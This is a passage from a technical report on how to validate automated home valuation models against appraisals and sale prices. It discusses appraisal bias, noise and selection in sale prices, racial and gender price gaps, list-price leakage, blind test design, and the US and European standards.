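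Fannie Mae may also have used the blind appraisal to set the asking price, which would have influenced the contract price. The contract price would then be an endogenous reference, meaning one influenced by the judgment it is used to test. Blind appraisals would look more accurate than they were, and fully independent appraisers might have come within 10% of the contract price less than 60.6% of the time. The blind appraisals' small average error of −1.0% is therefore weak evidence that they were unbiased. Informed appraisers could have seen the asking price as well as the contract price, and the two influences can't be separated in this study.

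None of these problems explains why the weighting changes so abruptly at the contract price. The evidence is strong that appraisers move towards the contract price, but weaker on how far they move.

### Working relationships and the 2009 reforms

Appraisers have a financial reason to avoid valuing a home below its contract price. Such a low appraisal can stop the sale or push the price down, and the loan officer and broker may lose income as a result. Agarwal, Song and Yao (2017), in *Relational Contracts, Reputational Concerns, and Appraiser Behavior*, linked about 3.7 million appraisals to the lenders that ordered them. After one additional low appraisal, an appraiser received 3.7% less work from the same lender the next month. One additional appraisal more than 15% above the contract price reduced the number of orders by 5.6%. The safest value for the appraiser is therefore at the contract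 price or a little above it.

Agarwal and colleagues also considered whether appraisers copy the contract price to save effort. They found little support for this, because appraisers used more comparables when they matched the contract price than when they exceeded it.

Familiarity with a particular client has a smaller effect. Eriksen and colleagues compared appraisers' work for their most frequent lender, loan officer and broker with their other work. When the equally weighted average was below the contract price, appraisers were 3.5 percentage points more likely to reach that price if all three were involved. The effect of a familiar loan officer grew with the shortfall. When the average was at least 5% below the contract price, appraisers were 17.8% more likely to reach that price for the officer they worked with most. But appraisers reached the contract price for 69% of all homes with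 a shortfall, so these relationships explain only a small part of the behaviour.

Before 2009, lenders could choose appraisers directly, and some stopped hiring those who reported low values. New York's attorney general alleged that Washington Mutual had pressed an appraisal company to report higher values. The Home Valuation Code of Conduct, which took effect in May 2009, prohibited lenders from influencing appraisals and required them to separate lending from appraisal work. Congress extended these rules to the rest of the mortgage industry in 2010. Appraisal management companies, intermediaries between lenders and appraisers, became more common.

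Among purchase loans that Fannie Mae acquired, the share with an appraisal at or above the sale price fell from 98% in 2007 to 94% in 2009, then rose to 96% by 2015. These figures exclude sales that fell through after a low appraisal. They also count an appraisal as matching the price if the buyer and seller lowered the price to meet it. The fall coincided with the housing crash, so the reforms may not explain all of it. Still, Inside Mortgage Finance's *Appraisal Reforms Seen as Having a Mixed Impact* reports that Ding and Nakamura, economists at the Philadelphia Fed, found that the reforms made inflated appraisals less likely and mortgages harder to get.

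Management companies made only a modest difference in the 6.5 million appraisals. When the average was below the contract price, appraisers who worked through a management company were 3.3 percentage points less likely to raise the value enough to reach the contract price. They still valued 68.7% of these homes above the average. The reforms limited lenders' influence over appraisers but did not stop lenders from disclosing the contract price. Eriksen and colleagues suggest reconsidering that practice and letting appraisers report a range instead of a single figure.

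### Rural homes

Rural appraisers have fewer similar sales to work from, so they must rely more on judgment. In *Appraisal Accuracy and Automated Valuation Models in Rural Areas*, Bogin and Shui (2018) found that about 25% of rural appraisals were more than 5% above the contract price, compared with 12.7% of urban ones.

Bogin and Shui treat this as a sign of greater upward bias in rural areas, but noise alone could produce the same difference. If appraisals followed a bell curve centred on the contract price, 12.7% of them would be more than 5% above that price with a standard deviation of 4.4%, and 25% would be with a standard deviation of 7.4%. Real appraisals pile up at the contract price instead of following a bell curve, so this is only an illustration. Blind appraisals could separate bias from noise, which this comparison can't do.

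Either explanation makes rural appraisals a worse reference, but replacing them with an AVM might not help. The best model that Bogin and Shui trained on rural sales alone had a typical error of about 30%, which fell to about 18% when they added urban sales to the training data.

### Are refinance appraisals a better reference?

A refinance has no contract price to influence the appraiser, but the borrower often needs the appraised value to reach a certain figure. Suppose an owner wants to borrow $320,000 and will get a better interest rate if the loan is no more than 80% of the home's value. To get that rate, the owner needs an appraisal of at least $400,000.

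In *Collateral Valuation and Borrower Financial Constraints*, Agarwal, Ben-David and Yao (2013) studied more than a million pairs of transactions on the same homes from 1990 to 2011. They compared refinance appraisals with the homes' later sale prices, and used homes that sold twice to account for general price changes. The appraisals were 4.6% too high when the owner only changed the terms of the loan and 6.8% too high when the owner also took out cash. The excess was about 2 percentage points larger when a mortgage broker or other third party arranged the loan. When the owner took out no cash, the excess was also larger at or just below the loan-to-value thresholds where interest rates rise.

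These estimates rely on the later sale price being unbiased and cover only homes that eventually sold. Owners who borrow heavily may spend less on maintenance, which would lower the later price and make an accurate appraisal look inflated. Agarwal and colleagues tested for selection and for changes in the homes' quality, and their results largely held.

Most of the data come from before the 2009 reforms, so the bias may be smaller now. Agarwal and colleagues (2017) cite later research that found inflated refinance valuations fell by 20% at large lenders. Most of the problem remains, so a validator should not assume that a refinance appraisal is independent just because there was no sale.

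### Checks for any set of appraisals

A validator can start by listing every figure the appraiser might have known, such as the contract price, the list price, an earlier appraisal, or the value the loan required. For each figure K, the validator calculates (A − K) / K for all the homes, where A is the appraised value, and plots the results in narrow bins. Independent appraisals should form a fairly smooth curve around zero. A spike at zero with a gap just below it suggests the appraisers were aiming for K.

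Some exact matches happen by chance because people like round numbers, so the validator needs a baseline rate. Blind appraisals can provide one, and in the foreclosure study 3.0% of them were exact matches. Sales in which the seller gives the buyer a concession provide another. About a third of purchases include a concession, which averages about 2% of the price. Market value excludes the effect of these concessions, so an independent appraiser has no reason to favour the full contract price over the price net of the concession. But Doerner and Susin found that 34% of appraisals equalled the full price to the nearest $1,000, while only 2% equalled the net price.

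FHFA's *Uniform Appraisal Dataset* provides public statistics by area and period, which can help a validator put a lender's appraisals in context. According to the Appraisal Institute (2025), a new appraisal report was due to become mandatory on 2 November 2026, so it is safer to analyse old and new reports separately. If the reports list the adjusted comparables, the validator can calculate their equally weighted average and look for a jump in the weighting at K. This may reveal bias even when few appraisals match K exactly.

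Homes appraised twice within a few months show how noisy the appraisals are. If two appraisers have unrelated errors with the same standard deviation σ, the difference between their values has a standard deviation of √2 × σ. The regression results in the foreclosure study imply that this difference had a standard deviation of about 17%, so σ would be about 12%. A few extreme cases may have inflated this estimate, but it also leaves out any error the two appraisers shared, because shared error cancels in the difference. If σ is 12%, even an AVM that matched market value exactly would show a typical error of 12% against these appraisals.

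The most direct check is to commission new appraisals. For a random sample of homes under contract, the validator hires two appraisers per home, gives them the same instructions, and tells only one of them the contract price. This removes the difference in purpose that complicates the foreclosure study. If the values vary as much as they did in that study, about 300 homes would be enough to estimate the average effect of knowing the contract price with a standard error of 1 percentage point.

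The blind appraiser may still find the list price online, so the validator has to order the appraisal before the owner lists the home. The validator also has to keep the result from the owner and the agent so that it cannot influence the asking price.

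## Checking sale prices before using them as the reference

Blind appraisals cost money and take time to arrange, whereas county records already contain millions of sale prices. But the $400,000 the buyer paid for the house may differ from its market value. Only some kinds of error in sale prices cancel out over many sales, so a validator needs to know the size and direction of each kind.

### Noise

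Nobody can sell the same home a hundred times on one day, so researchers measure noise using homes that sold more than once. Kotova and Zhang (2021), in *Liquidity in Residential Real Estate Markets*, used 11 million sales in 472 US counties from 2000 to 2016 and fitted this equation:

log price = house effect + county-month effect + effect of characteristics over time + residual

The house effect captures everything lasting about a home, including features that no database records, such as its view. The county-month effect captures the local market, and the third term allows large houses, for example, to appreciate faster than small ones. The residual is the part of the price that these three terms don't explain. Its standard deviation averaged 18.3% across counties and was between 14.0% and 22.7% in the middle 80% of them. Rochester and Baltimore had almost the same average prices, but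 the standard deviation was 14.1% in Rochester and 27.5% in Baltimore.

Kotova and Zhang explain this variation by how well a home suits its buyer and how long its seller can wait. In their model, a seller who keeps a home on the market another month gets about 5% more. Earlier estimates of the cost of selling quickly ranged from 1.9% to about 11%.

The 18.3% probably overstates the noise in ordinary sales, because the residual also includes value that owners add between sales, such as a new bathroom. Giacoletti, in *Idiosyncratic Risk in Housing Markets*, reduced this problem by adding remodelling permits to the sales records for Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco. He also left out foreclosed homes that banks resold, and homes resold within a year. The unexplained part of owners' gains then had a standard deviation of roughly 11% to 18%, depending on the city and year. Each gain depends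 on both the purchase price and the later sale price. If the two prices are equally noisy and their errors are unrelated, the standard deviation for a single price is smaller by a factor of √2, or about 8% to 13%.

Zillow's published accuracy gives a rough upper limit on the noise in sale prices. The median error of its off-market estimates is 7.01%, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 10.4% if the errors follow a bell curve. That figure includes both the model's error and the noise in prices, so the noise alone should be no larger. The limit is too low if Zillow's published estimates influenced the prices. A standard deviation of around 10% is therefore a reasonable starting assumption for the noise in an ordinary US sale price.

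A validator can estimate the local figure from homes that sold twice with no recorded remodelling in between. For each home, the validator takes the change in log price and subtracts the change in a local price index. If σ is the noise in one sale, T the years between the sales, and k the rate at which homes drift away from the index, then

variance of the adjusted change = 2σ² + kT

Plotting the variance against T and extending the line back to T = 0 gives 2σ². If the line meets the axis at 0.02, σ² is 0.01 and the noise is about 10%. Giacoletti found that the unexplained variation did not grow with the length of ownership, so k should be small. This also suggests that most of the noise arises at the sale rather than building up as the home changes.

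Noise also differs between neighbourhoods. *Idiosyncratic Risk of House Prices*, which covers about 26 million sales in 7,580 zip codes, reports more noise at both ends of the household income range than in the middle. A model that was equally close to market value everywhere would therefore look less accurate in the poorest and richest areas.

### Homes that never sell

Sale prices exist only for homes that sell, and those homes are not a random sample. Smaller "starter homes" are widely thought to sell more often than expensive ones, and the share of expensive homes among sales varies over the business cycle, according to *Do Housing Transactions Provide Misleading Evidence about the Course of Housing Values?*

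Selection matters most when a lender uses a model for refinancing. Suppose a group of homes look identical in the records, but the renovated ones are worth $420,000 and the dated ones $360,000. Many owners renovate before selling, so 80% of the homes that sell are renovated, and their average price is $408,000. A model trained on these sales values every home in the group at $408,000 and shows no average error when the validator tests it on other sales. But if only 40% of the refinanced homes are renovated, their average value is $384,000, and the model overvalues them by 6.25% on average. Testing on more sales would not reveal this error, because the sample would still exclude homes that didn't sell.

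The decision to sell can also depend on the price itself. An owner who owes more than a buyer will offer usually can't sell without finding extra cash, so in a falling market some of the lowest-priced sales never happen. Korteweg and Sorensen (2012), in *Estimating Loan-to-Value and Foreclosure Behavior*, dealt with this by modelling prices together with owners' decisions to sell. A later version of the work, *Estimating Loan-to-value Distributions*, estimates that the owners of 35% of single-family homes in Alameda, California, owed more than their home was worth, compared with 19% under existing methods. The 35% figure depends on the model's assumptions, but the difference is large enough to matter to lenders.

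The direction of the bias can vary. *Selection bias in housing price indexes* (2023) found that selection significantly exaggerated the swings in Florida's house prices between 2002 and 2020. *Sample Selection Bias and Repeat-Sales Index Estimates* (Gatzlaff and Haurin, 1997) found that an index of homes that had sold more than once in Dade County, Florida, was a biased measure of all homes. The noise estimates above also come from homes that sold more than once, so they may not apply exactly to homes that rarely sell.

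The validator can reweight the test to correct for recorded differences between sold and refinanced homes. Suppose small homes make up 60% of sales but 40% of refinancings, and the model's average error is 6% on small homes and 10% on large ones. Its average error is 7.6% on the homes that sold, but 8.4% after reweighting them to match the mix of refinancings.

Reweighting can't correct for unrecorded renovations. To look for them, the validator can commission blind appraisals for two random samples, one of homes about to go on the market and one of homes whose owners are refinancing, and compare the average gap between model and appraisal in each. Any appraisal bias common to both samples cancels out. If the appraisals typically miss by 12%, the model by 8%, and the two errors are unrelated, about 400 homes in each sample would give a standard error of 1 percentage point for the difference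 between the two average gaps.

### Who is buying and who is selling

In Yiu and Cheung's equation, the individual buyer's effect averages zero across all sales, but not necessarily within a group of buyers.

Goldsmith-Pinkham and Shue (2020), in *The Gender Gap in Housing Returns*, compared prices for the same homes when single men and single women bought or sold them, adjusting for zip code and month of sale. Women paid 1% to 2% more than men when buying and received 2% to 3% less when selling. Women listed their homes for less, and they negotiated worse discounts from the list price both as buyers and as sellers. Prices were highest when a man sold to a woman and lowest when a woman sold to a man.

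Differences in upkeep don't seem to explain the gap, which remained large for homes whose listings mentioned no upgrades. It shrank towards zero in tight markets, where several buyers bid against each other and one-to-one bargaining matters less. Goldsmith-Pinkham and Shue caution that women may not be worse negotiators, since some may prefer a quicker or less confrontational sale. The gap may also vary by country, as researchers who used a similar method in Denmark found smaller differences that were not statistically significant.

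Black and Hispanic buyers also pay more than white buyers for the same home. Bayer, Casey and colleagues (2017), in *Racial and ethnic price differentials in the housing market*, studied about two million sales in and around Chicago, Los Angeles, San Francisco and the Baltimore–Washington corridor. They compared sales of the same house and adjusted for price changes in each neighbourhood. Black buyers paid 1.6% more and Hispanic buyers 1.7% more. After controls for income and down payment, the premiums rose to 2.1% and 2.2%.

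The cause is less clear. Bayer and colleagues found similar premiums whatever the seller's race, and if anything larger ones when buyer and seller were from the same group. This is evidence against direct prejudice by sellers as the main explanation. In *Racial Housing Price Differentials and Neighborhood Segregation*, Box-Couillard and Christensen (2024) analysed 40 million sales and found that non-white buyers paid a premium when they bought from sellers outside their own group. They found premiums for Black and Hispanic buyers everywhere, with larger ones in neighbourhoods with more non-white residents.

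A 2% premium can mislead a validator even when the noise is 10%. If a model correctly values a home at $400,000 and a Black buyer pays $408,000, the model appears to be 2% too low. With 1,000 such sales, the standard error is only about 0.3 percentage points, so the validator would confidently report a bias that the model doesn't have.

A validator can measure these premiums by adding the buyer's group to the equation that Kotova and Zhang used. US mortgage applications record race, and Bayer and colleagues used the census tract, loan amount, year and lender to match about 67% of sales to an application. This method leaves out cash buyers because they don't apply for mortgages.

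### When an appraisal changes the price

A low appraisal can change the sale price that a validator later uses to judge the appraiser. Suppose the buyer of the $400,000 house has $80,000 in cash and the lender will lend at most 80% of the home's value. If the appraisal comes in at $380,000, the maximum loan falls from $320,000 to $304,000. The buyer must find another $16,000, persuade the seller to accept less, or give up the purchase.

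Most sales databases omit contracts that fell through. *Housing Market Effects of Appraising Below Contract* (Fout and Yao, 2016) uses appraisals for both completed and failed sales in the 20 largest US markets from September 2011 to August 2012. About 8.2% of the appraisals were at least 2% below the contract price. The table shows what happened within 90 days of the contract; the few remaining homes sold for more than the contract price.

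| Outcome | Appraisal at least 2% below the contract price | All other appraisals |
|---|---|---|
| Sold below the contract price | 51% | 8% |
| Delayed or cancelled | 32% | 25% |
| Sold at the contract price | 15% | 65% |

Fout and Yao also report that 45% of all contracts were delayed or cancelled, apparently in a wider sample, so the difference between the columns is more informative than the percentages in either one. Part of that difference may come from the condition of the homes, since poor condition can cause both a low appraisal and a failed sale. After they controlled for condition and other factors, low appraisals raised the chance of delay or cancellation by about 3 percentage points on average, less than half the raw difference of 7 points.

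The effect on price was larger. For every 1% that the appraisal fell short of the contract price C, the final price P fell by about 0.5%. When the appraisal A is below C, this means that on average

P = C − ½(C − A)

A − P = ½(A − C)

If the house under contract for $400,000 were appraised at $380,000, it would sell for about $390,000. The appraisal is 5% below the contract price but only 2.6% below the sale price, so the price change removes half of the appraiser's apparent error. An AVM that also estimated $380,000 would look more accurate too, even if both estimates were low because the records understated the home's floor area. Fout and Yao warn that an appraiser and an AVM may both undervalue an unusual property because neither has enough comparable sales.

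Low appraisals were much more common when the contract price exceeded Fannie Mae's AVM estimate, which suggests that some buyers had agreed to pay too much. In those cases, renegotiation may bring the price closer to market value. But the appraisal still influenced the new price, so the validator shouldn't count agreement between the two as independent evidence.

Low appraisals have a small effect on the market as a whole. They reduced the price of the affected homes by 3.5% on average, but only 6.9% of completed sales had one, so the average price fell by about 0.2%. In Las Vegas and Miami, where prices had crashed and low appraisals were common, the average price fell by 0.7%. Low appraisals also prevented or delayed about 0.3% of sales.

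To check for this influence, a validator needs both the contract price and the sale price. Where the appraisal was low, the validator can calculate the model's error against each price and compare the results. The contract price is the better reference for judging the appraiser because it predates the appraisal. The validator should also keep failed contracts in the file, or the test will omit the sales that low appraisals stopped.

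### Seller concessions

A contract price can also include money that the seller returns to the buyer. Suppose a buyer who is short of cash offers $412,000 for the house if the seller pays $12,000 towards the buyer's closing costs. The seller keeps $400,000, but the lender may lend 80% of $412,000, which is $9,600 more than 80% of a plain $400,000 sale. A model that correctly values the house at $400,000 appears to be 2.9% too low when compared with the contract price.

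Concessions of about 2% on a third of purchases raise the average contract price by up to about 0.7%. The effect is larger where concessions are more common.

Jackson subtracts the full dollar amount of concessions from the contract price. Researchers at Freddie Mac instead excluded contracts with concessions above 3%. Subtraction keeps more sales in the sample, but it may overcorrect, because buyers in general might not value a concession at its full amount. A validator can calculate the model's bias with and without the subtraction and treat the two results as a range.

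Neither method works if the contract doesn't show the payment. Fout and Yao cite Ben-David (2011), who presented evidence that some buyers and sellers colluded to inflate prices so that the buyer could borrow more.

### The dispute over majority-Black neighbourhoods

Buyers may also pay less for any home in a neighbourhood because of who lives there. *Biased appraisals and the devaluation of housing in Black neighborhoods* defends the best-known estimate of this discount, which Brookings, a Washington think tank, first published in 2018. Median home values in majority-Black neighbourhoods are 55% lower than in white ones. After controls for the homes' characteristics and for local features such as schools, transport and shops, the gap is 23%, or about $48,000 per home. Controlling for residents' income and education as well reduces it only to 22%. Brookings considers racial discrimination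 the best explanation, but does not claim to know exactly how it lowers values.

This is compatible with the finding that Black buyers pay about 2% more, because Bayer and colleagues compared different buyers of the same home, whereas Brookings compared similar homes in different neighbourhoods. A Black buyer could pay 2% more than a white buyer would for the same home, even if the home's location lowers its price. Brookings also used Census home values and Zillow figures per square foot rather than individual sale prices. Jackson describes the Census values as owners' own reports and the Zillow figures as median list prices.

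Edward Pinto and Tobias Peter of the American Enterprise Institute argue that the gap in the Brookings model reflects differences in income and wealth rather than race. According to Brookings, Pinto and Peter reduced the gap to 16% by grouping neighbourhoods by income, then to 9% by replacing nearly all the other controls with the share of households headed by single mothers. Brookings replied that these results depended on leaving out the poorest and richest neighbourhoods. When it included them and kept its own controls, the gap was at least 14% in every income group.

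Pinto and Peter then added the neighbourhood's average credit score to the 23 controls. In *Faulty Evidence and Misdiagnosed Solutions*, testimony to a US House committee, Peter (2022) reports that this one variable explains the entire gap, changing the estimate for majority-Black neighbourhoods from −21.8% to +0.3%. Peter also asks why higher-income Black buyers rarely choose majority-Black neighbourhoods if comparable homes there really cost over 20% less.

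Brookings had already objected to an earlier version of this test, in which a 13% gap remained after adding the score. It argued that outsiders can't check whether race plays a part in the score, because the company behind it doesn't disclose the calculation. Peter answers that the underlying credit scores don't use race, citing a Federal Reserve report. Brookings also objected to another AEI control, the share of mortgages with a single applicant, because 70% of approved Black applicants apply alone, compared with 50% of white applicants. Brookings's alternative models gave gaps of 15% to 29%.

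Brookings' strongest evidence is a comparison with Hispanic neighbourhoods, where incomes and education are broadly similar to those in Black neighbourhoods. With controls for income and education, the gap was 3% for Hispanic neighbourhoods and 23% for Black ones. These factors therefore explain most of the gap for Hispanic neighbourhoods but little of it for Black ones. This doesn't rule out Peter's explanation, because the two groups of neighbourhoods may differ in wealth or credit.

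Nobody can settle the dispute with sales data alone, because the two sides disagree about what the credit score represents. Let B equal 1 for a majority-Black neighbourhood and 0 otherwise, and let S be the average credit score:

log price = βB + γS + other controls + residual

If researchers leave out S, the estimated effect of B becomes β + γδ, where δ is the difference in credit scores between majority-Black and other neighbourhoods with the same controls. Peter's result implies that β is about zero and γδ accounts for the whole gap of roughly 22%. There are at least two explanations for this:

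- Credit scores reflect things that buyers care about and the other controls miss, such as how well owners maintain their homes. In this case S belongs in the model, and the gap of 22% exaggerates discrimination.
- Discrimination lowers home values, which leaves owners with less wealth and worse credit. In this case S is partly a result of discrimination, and controlling for it hides some of the effect that the researchers want to measure.

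Both explanations can produce the same prices, credit scores and neighbourhoods, and both may be partly true. More sales would make β and γ more precise but would not show which explanation is right. Comparing repeat sales of the same home doesn't help, because the house effect absorbs any neighbourhood discount that stays the same over time. Researchers would need evidence from outside the sales records, such as an experiment that shows buyers identical homes and varies only what they learn about the neighbourhood's residents.

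A validator whose target is market value doesn't have to decide how much discrimination lowers sale prices, because market value includes whatever discount buyers actually apply. If the target is the price without discrimination, the correction could range from nothing to more than 20%, and the validator should report results across that range.

### Why prices are still worth using

A buyer who overpays or a seller who accepts too little loses money, so both have a reason to get the price right. Competing offers from other buyers also limit how far off the price can be. Appraisers don't bear these losses, and Agarwal and colleagues found that they can lose work by reporting low values.

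Sale prices are also far more numerous than blind appraisals. Eriksen and colleagues had 8,533 blind appraisals, whereas Box-Couillard and Christensen had 40 million sales. If the noise is 10% and the errors are unrelated to each other, 10,000 sales give a model's average error with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points. A lender with only 100 sales in a county would have a standard error of at least 1 point, but could still detect a serious bias.

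The errors in sale prices that don't average out are fairly small across the market. Concessions and low appraisals each shift the average price by less than 1%, whereas knowing the contract price raised appraisals of foreclosed homes by about 4.2%. So for homes that resemble those on the market, sale prices are usually a better reference than appraisals for measuring a model's average error. For refinancing, the validator still has to account for homes that never sell.

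## Keeping the model's influence out of the test

Even on homes like those on the market, a test against sale prices can make an AVM look more accurate than it is. The model may take the list price as an input, which helps it much as knowing the contract price helps an appraiser. Its published estimates may also influence what sellers ask and buyers offer, and so move the sale price towards the estimate. A validator can keep the list price out of the estimate by recording it before the owner lists the home. The influence of published estimates is harder to remove because it is already in the sale price, so the validator has to estimate its size.

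### How much the list price helps

Suppose the AVM made its $380,000 estimate for the $400,000 house before the listing, an error of −5.0%. The owner then asks $415,000, and the company reruns the model with a weight of 80% on the list price. The estimate rises to $408,000 and the error shrinks to 2.0%, although the model has no new information about the house itself. If the buyer refinances a few years later, there is no list price to use, so the lender should expect errors closer to 5%.

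In *How Accurate Is a Zestimate?*, Firks (2026), an Illinois estate agent, quotes Zillow's accuracy figures of 8 August 2026. The median error was 1.78% for homes on the market and 7.20% for homes off it, or about $7,000 and $29,000 on a $400,000 house. According to Firks, the on-market figure compares the sale price with the last estimate before the home went under contract, when the model already had the list price.

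The list price probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Listings also correct outdated facts about the home, and the last estimate before a contract may be much closer in time to the sale than an off-market estimate. The two groups may also contain different kinds of homes. Zillow's *What is a Zestimate?* explains that a home that stays on the market for unusually long, sometimes about a year or more, may go back to an off-market valuation. That would remove some of the hardest-to-price homes from the on-market group.

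Comparing estimates for the same set of homes before and after listing removes most of the differences between the homes. Zillow's *Home Value Estimates* does this for King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, using listings from December 2016 and January 2017. Of the homes that sold, 359 had estimates from both Zillow and its competitor Redfin before listing, and 404 had both afterwards.

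| Median error against the sale price | Before listing | After listing |
|---|---|---|
| Redfin estimate | 9.1% | 2.7% |
| Zillow estimate | 7.8% | 4.1% |
| List price | – | 3.6% |

Zillow attributed its own improvement mainly to better facts about the homes, and Redfin's to the use of the list price. Zillow had an interest in that conclusion, but a typing error in South Carolina supports it. A home was listed at $129,900,000 instead of $129,900, and Redfin's website showed an estimate of more than $130 million, while Zillow's showed about $120,000. The home sold for $130,000. At the time, Zillow used the list price only to choose between estimates it had calculated without that price. Zillow now uses the list price as an input to the Zestimate, though it says the estimate does not simply mirror it.

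A validator testing estimates for listed homes should compare them with the list price as well as the sale price. Zillow's *Putting Accuracy in Context* covers 1.95 million sales in 2016. The Zestimate's median error fell from 7.7% at listing to 3.6% just before the sale, but the final list price was closer to the sale price, with an error of 2.7%. In King County, Redfin's estimate did beat the list price, by 0.9 percentage points. That margin is a better measure of the model's contribution than the fall in its error from 9.1% to 2.7%.

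### A test that starts before the listing

For a blind test, the validator needs estimates from before anyone knows which homes will sell:

1. Draw a random sample of all homes in the area, not just current listings.
2. Run the model on the whole sample every month, and store each estimate with its date and the version of the model.
3. When an owner lists a home, take the last estimate from before the listing and match it to the later sale. Set a deadline, such as a year, and count the homes that don't sell by then.
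4. Adjust the estimate for the change in local prices between its date and the date of the contract.
5. Check that the training data included neither the home's own later sale nor any other sale after the date of the estimate.
6. Report how many homes had an estimate, the average and median errors, and how often the model missed by a lot in each direction.

The sample has to be large because few homes sell in any one year. *Does Human-Algorithm Feedback Loop Lead to Error Propagation?* (Fu, Jin and Liu, 2022) covers about 800,000 homes in Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh. Roughly 3% went on the market each year, and about 77% of the listings in Boston and Pittsburgh led to a recorded sale. At those rates, a validator who wants 1,000 sales in a year has to follow a little over 40,000 homes. Valuing that many homes costs little if the lender can run the model itself, but it may be expensive if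 a vendor charges for each estimate.

The stored estimates must be the ones the model produced at the time. Zillow's website charts past Zestimates for each home, but the company sometimes recalculates them with a newer algorithm. Zillow says later information, such as a future sale, never influences a historical estimate. But the developers may have chosen the new algorithm because it did well on sales from those years, in which case testing it on the same sales would overstate its accuracy. Zillow had to recover old copies of Redfin's pages from Google's cache to get Redfin's earlier estimates for King County.

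Future sales can also leak in through the training data. Developers often set aside a random tenth of past sales for testing and train the model on the rest. This keeps each test home's sale out of the training data, but the sale of the house next door a month later can still be included. The model would then value a home in March partly from April's prices. Splitting the data by date prevents this, and so does storing estimates in advance.

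Suppose the AVM valued the $400,000 house at $380,000 in February, the buyer signed the contract in May, and local prices rose 2% in between. Adjusting the estimate for that rise gives $387,600 and changes the error from −5.0% to −3.1%. The adjustment should stop at the contract date because the buyer and seller have agreed on the price by then. In Fu and colleagues' data, homes in Boston and Pittsburgh closed about five to six weeks after going under contract, so adjusting to the closing date would include over a month of irrelevant price changes. Using a price index from a source other than the model's developer is also safer.

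### Missing estimates and large errors

The share of homes with an estimate matters because the missing estimates may be the worst ones. In King County, Redfin had estimates for 95% of the homes before listing but only 83% afterwards, presumably because sellers could have them removed. Fu and colleagues found that Zillow was more likely to remove a Zestimate that was far from the list price. Suppose a model misses by more than 20% on 100 homes out of 1,000, and the company hides half of those 100 estimates. The published record then has 50 large errors among 950 homes, or 5.3% instead of 10%. A validator who stored every estimate before listing can still include the hidden ones in the test.

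A median error also gives little information about large mistakes. In Zillow's 2016 data, 16% of the estimates at the time of listing missed the sale price by more than 20%. If the errors had followed a bell curve with the same median error of 7.7%, only 8% would have missed by that much. A lender should check overvaluations separately, because they can lead to a loan larger than the home's value.

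Independent companies already run blind tests on a large scale. Kennedy (2023), the head of the testing company AVMetrics, described its procedure in a comment to US regulators. The company collects recent sales, removes the prices, and sends the same list of homes to every AVM vendor at once. It tests between 750,000 and 1.2 million records a quarter. Vendors have 48 hours to return their estimates, and AVMetrics checks that none of the models had access to the recent sale. Models could still use the list price, so AVMetrics has added a method that prevents them from anchoring on it. Kennedy says that most vendors consider the new method fairer.

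Kennedy also suggests rating each model by the share of its estimates within 10% of the sale price, and considers 200 to 300 recent sales in a region enough to measure this. That is enough to identify a poor model but not to rank similar ones. If the true share is 70%, a test on 250 sales will typically give a result between 64% and 76%.

### What the US and European standards require

The US rule from the OCC, Federal Reserve, FDIC, NCUA, CFPB and FHFA does not specify a reference. It requires confidence in the estimates, random sample testing, protection against data manipulation, an effort to avoid conflicts of interest, and compliance with nondiscrimination laws. It covers decisions about whether to make or change a mortgage, but not AVMs used only to monitor existing loans. FHFA's summary of the rule still listed these requirements in July 2026.

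A lender could therefore test a random sample against sale prices or appraisals, using estimates from before or after the listing. For the $400,000 house, the error is 5% or 2% depending on which estimate the lender uses. The agencies chose this flexibility so that institutions could adapt their controls to their size and to new technology. Guidance from 2010 also covers an AVM's accuracy, reliability and independence.

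Before the agencies adopted the rule, Kennedy warned that many lenders would do the absolute minimum. The agencies had estimated that the work would take about 13 to 18 hours a year, whereas Kennedy thought rigorous testing would take 100 to 400. Kennedy's company sells such tests, but the argument is reasonable because most lenders cannot see how their AVMs work and lack the data to test them properly. The agencies kept the flexible approach and said lenders could use outside testers.

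The European AVM Alliance's *European Standards for Statistical Valuation Methods for Residential Properties* (2022) are more detailed, setting market value as the target and requiring providers to disclose when they estimate something else. They also address test samples, benchmark values, coverage and accuracy, and set minimum requirements for performance reports. These are the industry's own standards, not law. The Alliance accepts both sale prices and human valuations as benchmarks, so two providers could follow its approach and still publish error rates that aren't comparable.

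### Evidence that estimates change prices

Fu and colleagues found that the Zestimate influences a home's list price, though Zillow says it neither sets nor influences the price. To show this, they used three changes that Zillow made to its algorithm in April, June and October 2019. Comparing Zestimates with prices would not have been enough, because a home in a good location will have a high Zestimate and a high price even if nobody looks at the website.

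Suppose an update raises the estimates for homes with garages by 3%. Buyers and sellers have no reason to start valuing garages more that week, so if list prices for these homes then rise relative to others, the new estimates are the likely cause. Fu and colleagues predicted each home's Zestimate from its characteristics, let the relationship change at each update, and measured how prices responded to the predicted Zestimate. The table shows the effect of a 1% higher Zestimate, with standard errors in brackets.

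| Effect on | All 2019 listings in the sample | Listings within about a month of an update |
|---|---|---|
| List price (estimate before listing) | +0.733% (0.043) | +0.579% (0.048) |
| Sale price, for a given list price (estimate after listing) | +0.081% (0.039) | +0.097% (0.045) |

The effect on list prices is large and fairly precise. The estimate for sale prices in the first column is based on only 1,059 sales, and its 95% confidence interval runs from nearly zero to about 0.16%. The estimate also became smaller and less significant when the researchers left out the June update.

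Neither row gives the total effect of the pre-listing estimate on the sale price. The 0.081% figure is for a fixed list price, so it omits any influence through the list price. In the same regression, sale prices rose 0.939% for each 1% increase in the list price. Multiplying this by 0.733 gives a total effect of about 0.7%. That is probably much too high, because list prices also reflect things sellers know about their homes that the researchers could not observe. A seller who asks too much because of a high Zestimate may have to lower the price later.

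*Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?* (Malik and Manzoor, 2023) also used Zillow's algorithm updates. It estimated that a home's sale price rises by 15% of the increase in its Zestimate, or $1,500 for a $10,000 increase.

The Zestimate seems to influence sale prices more when buyers and sellers are less sure of a home's value. In *Algorithmic Outputs as Information Source*, Yu (2020) studied 120,482 homes sold in the Philadelphia area between May 2017 and May 2019. Yu found that sale prices responded to changes in the Zestimate that were unrelated to the homes, and that people relied on it more when they struggled to agree on a price from their own information. Fu and colleagues caution that most earlier research on the Zestimate used Zillow's recalculated charts, which may differ from what buyers and sellers saw.

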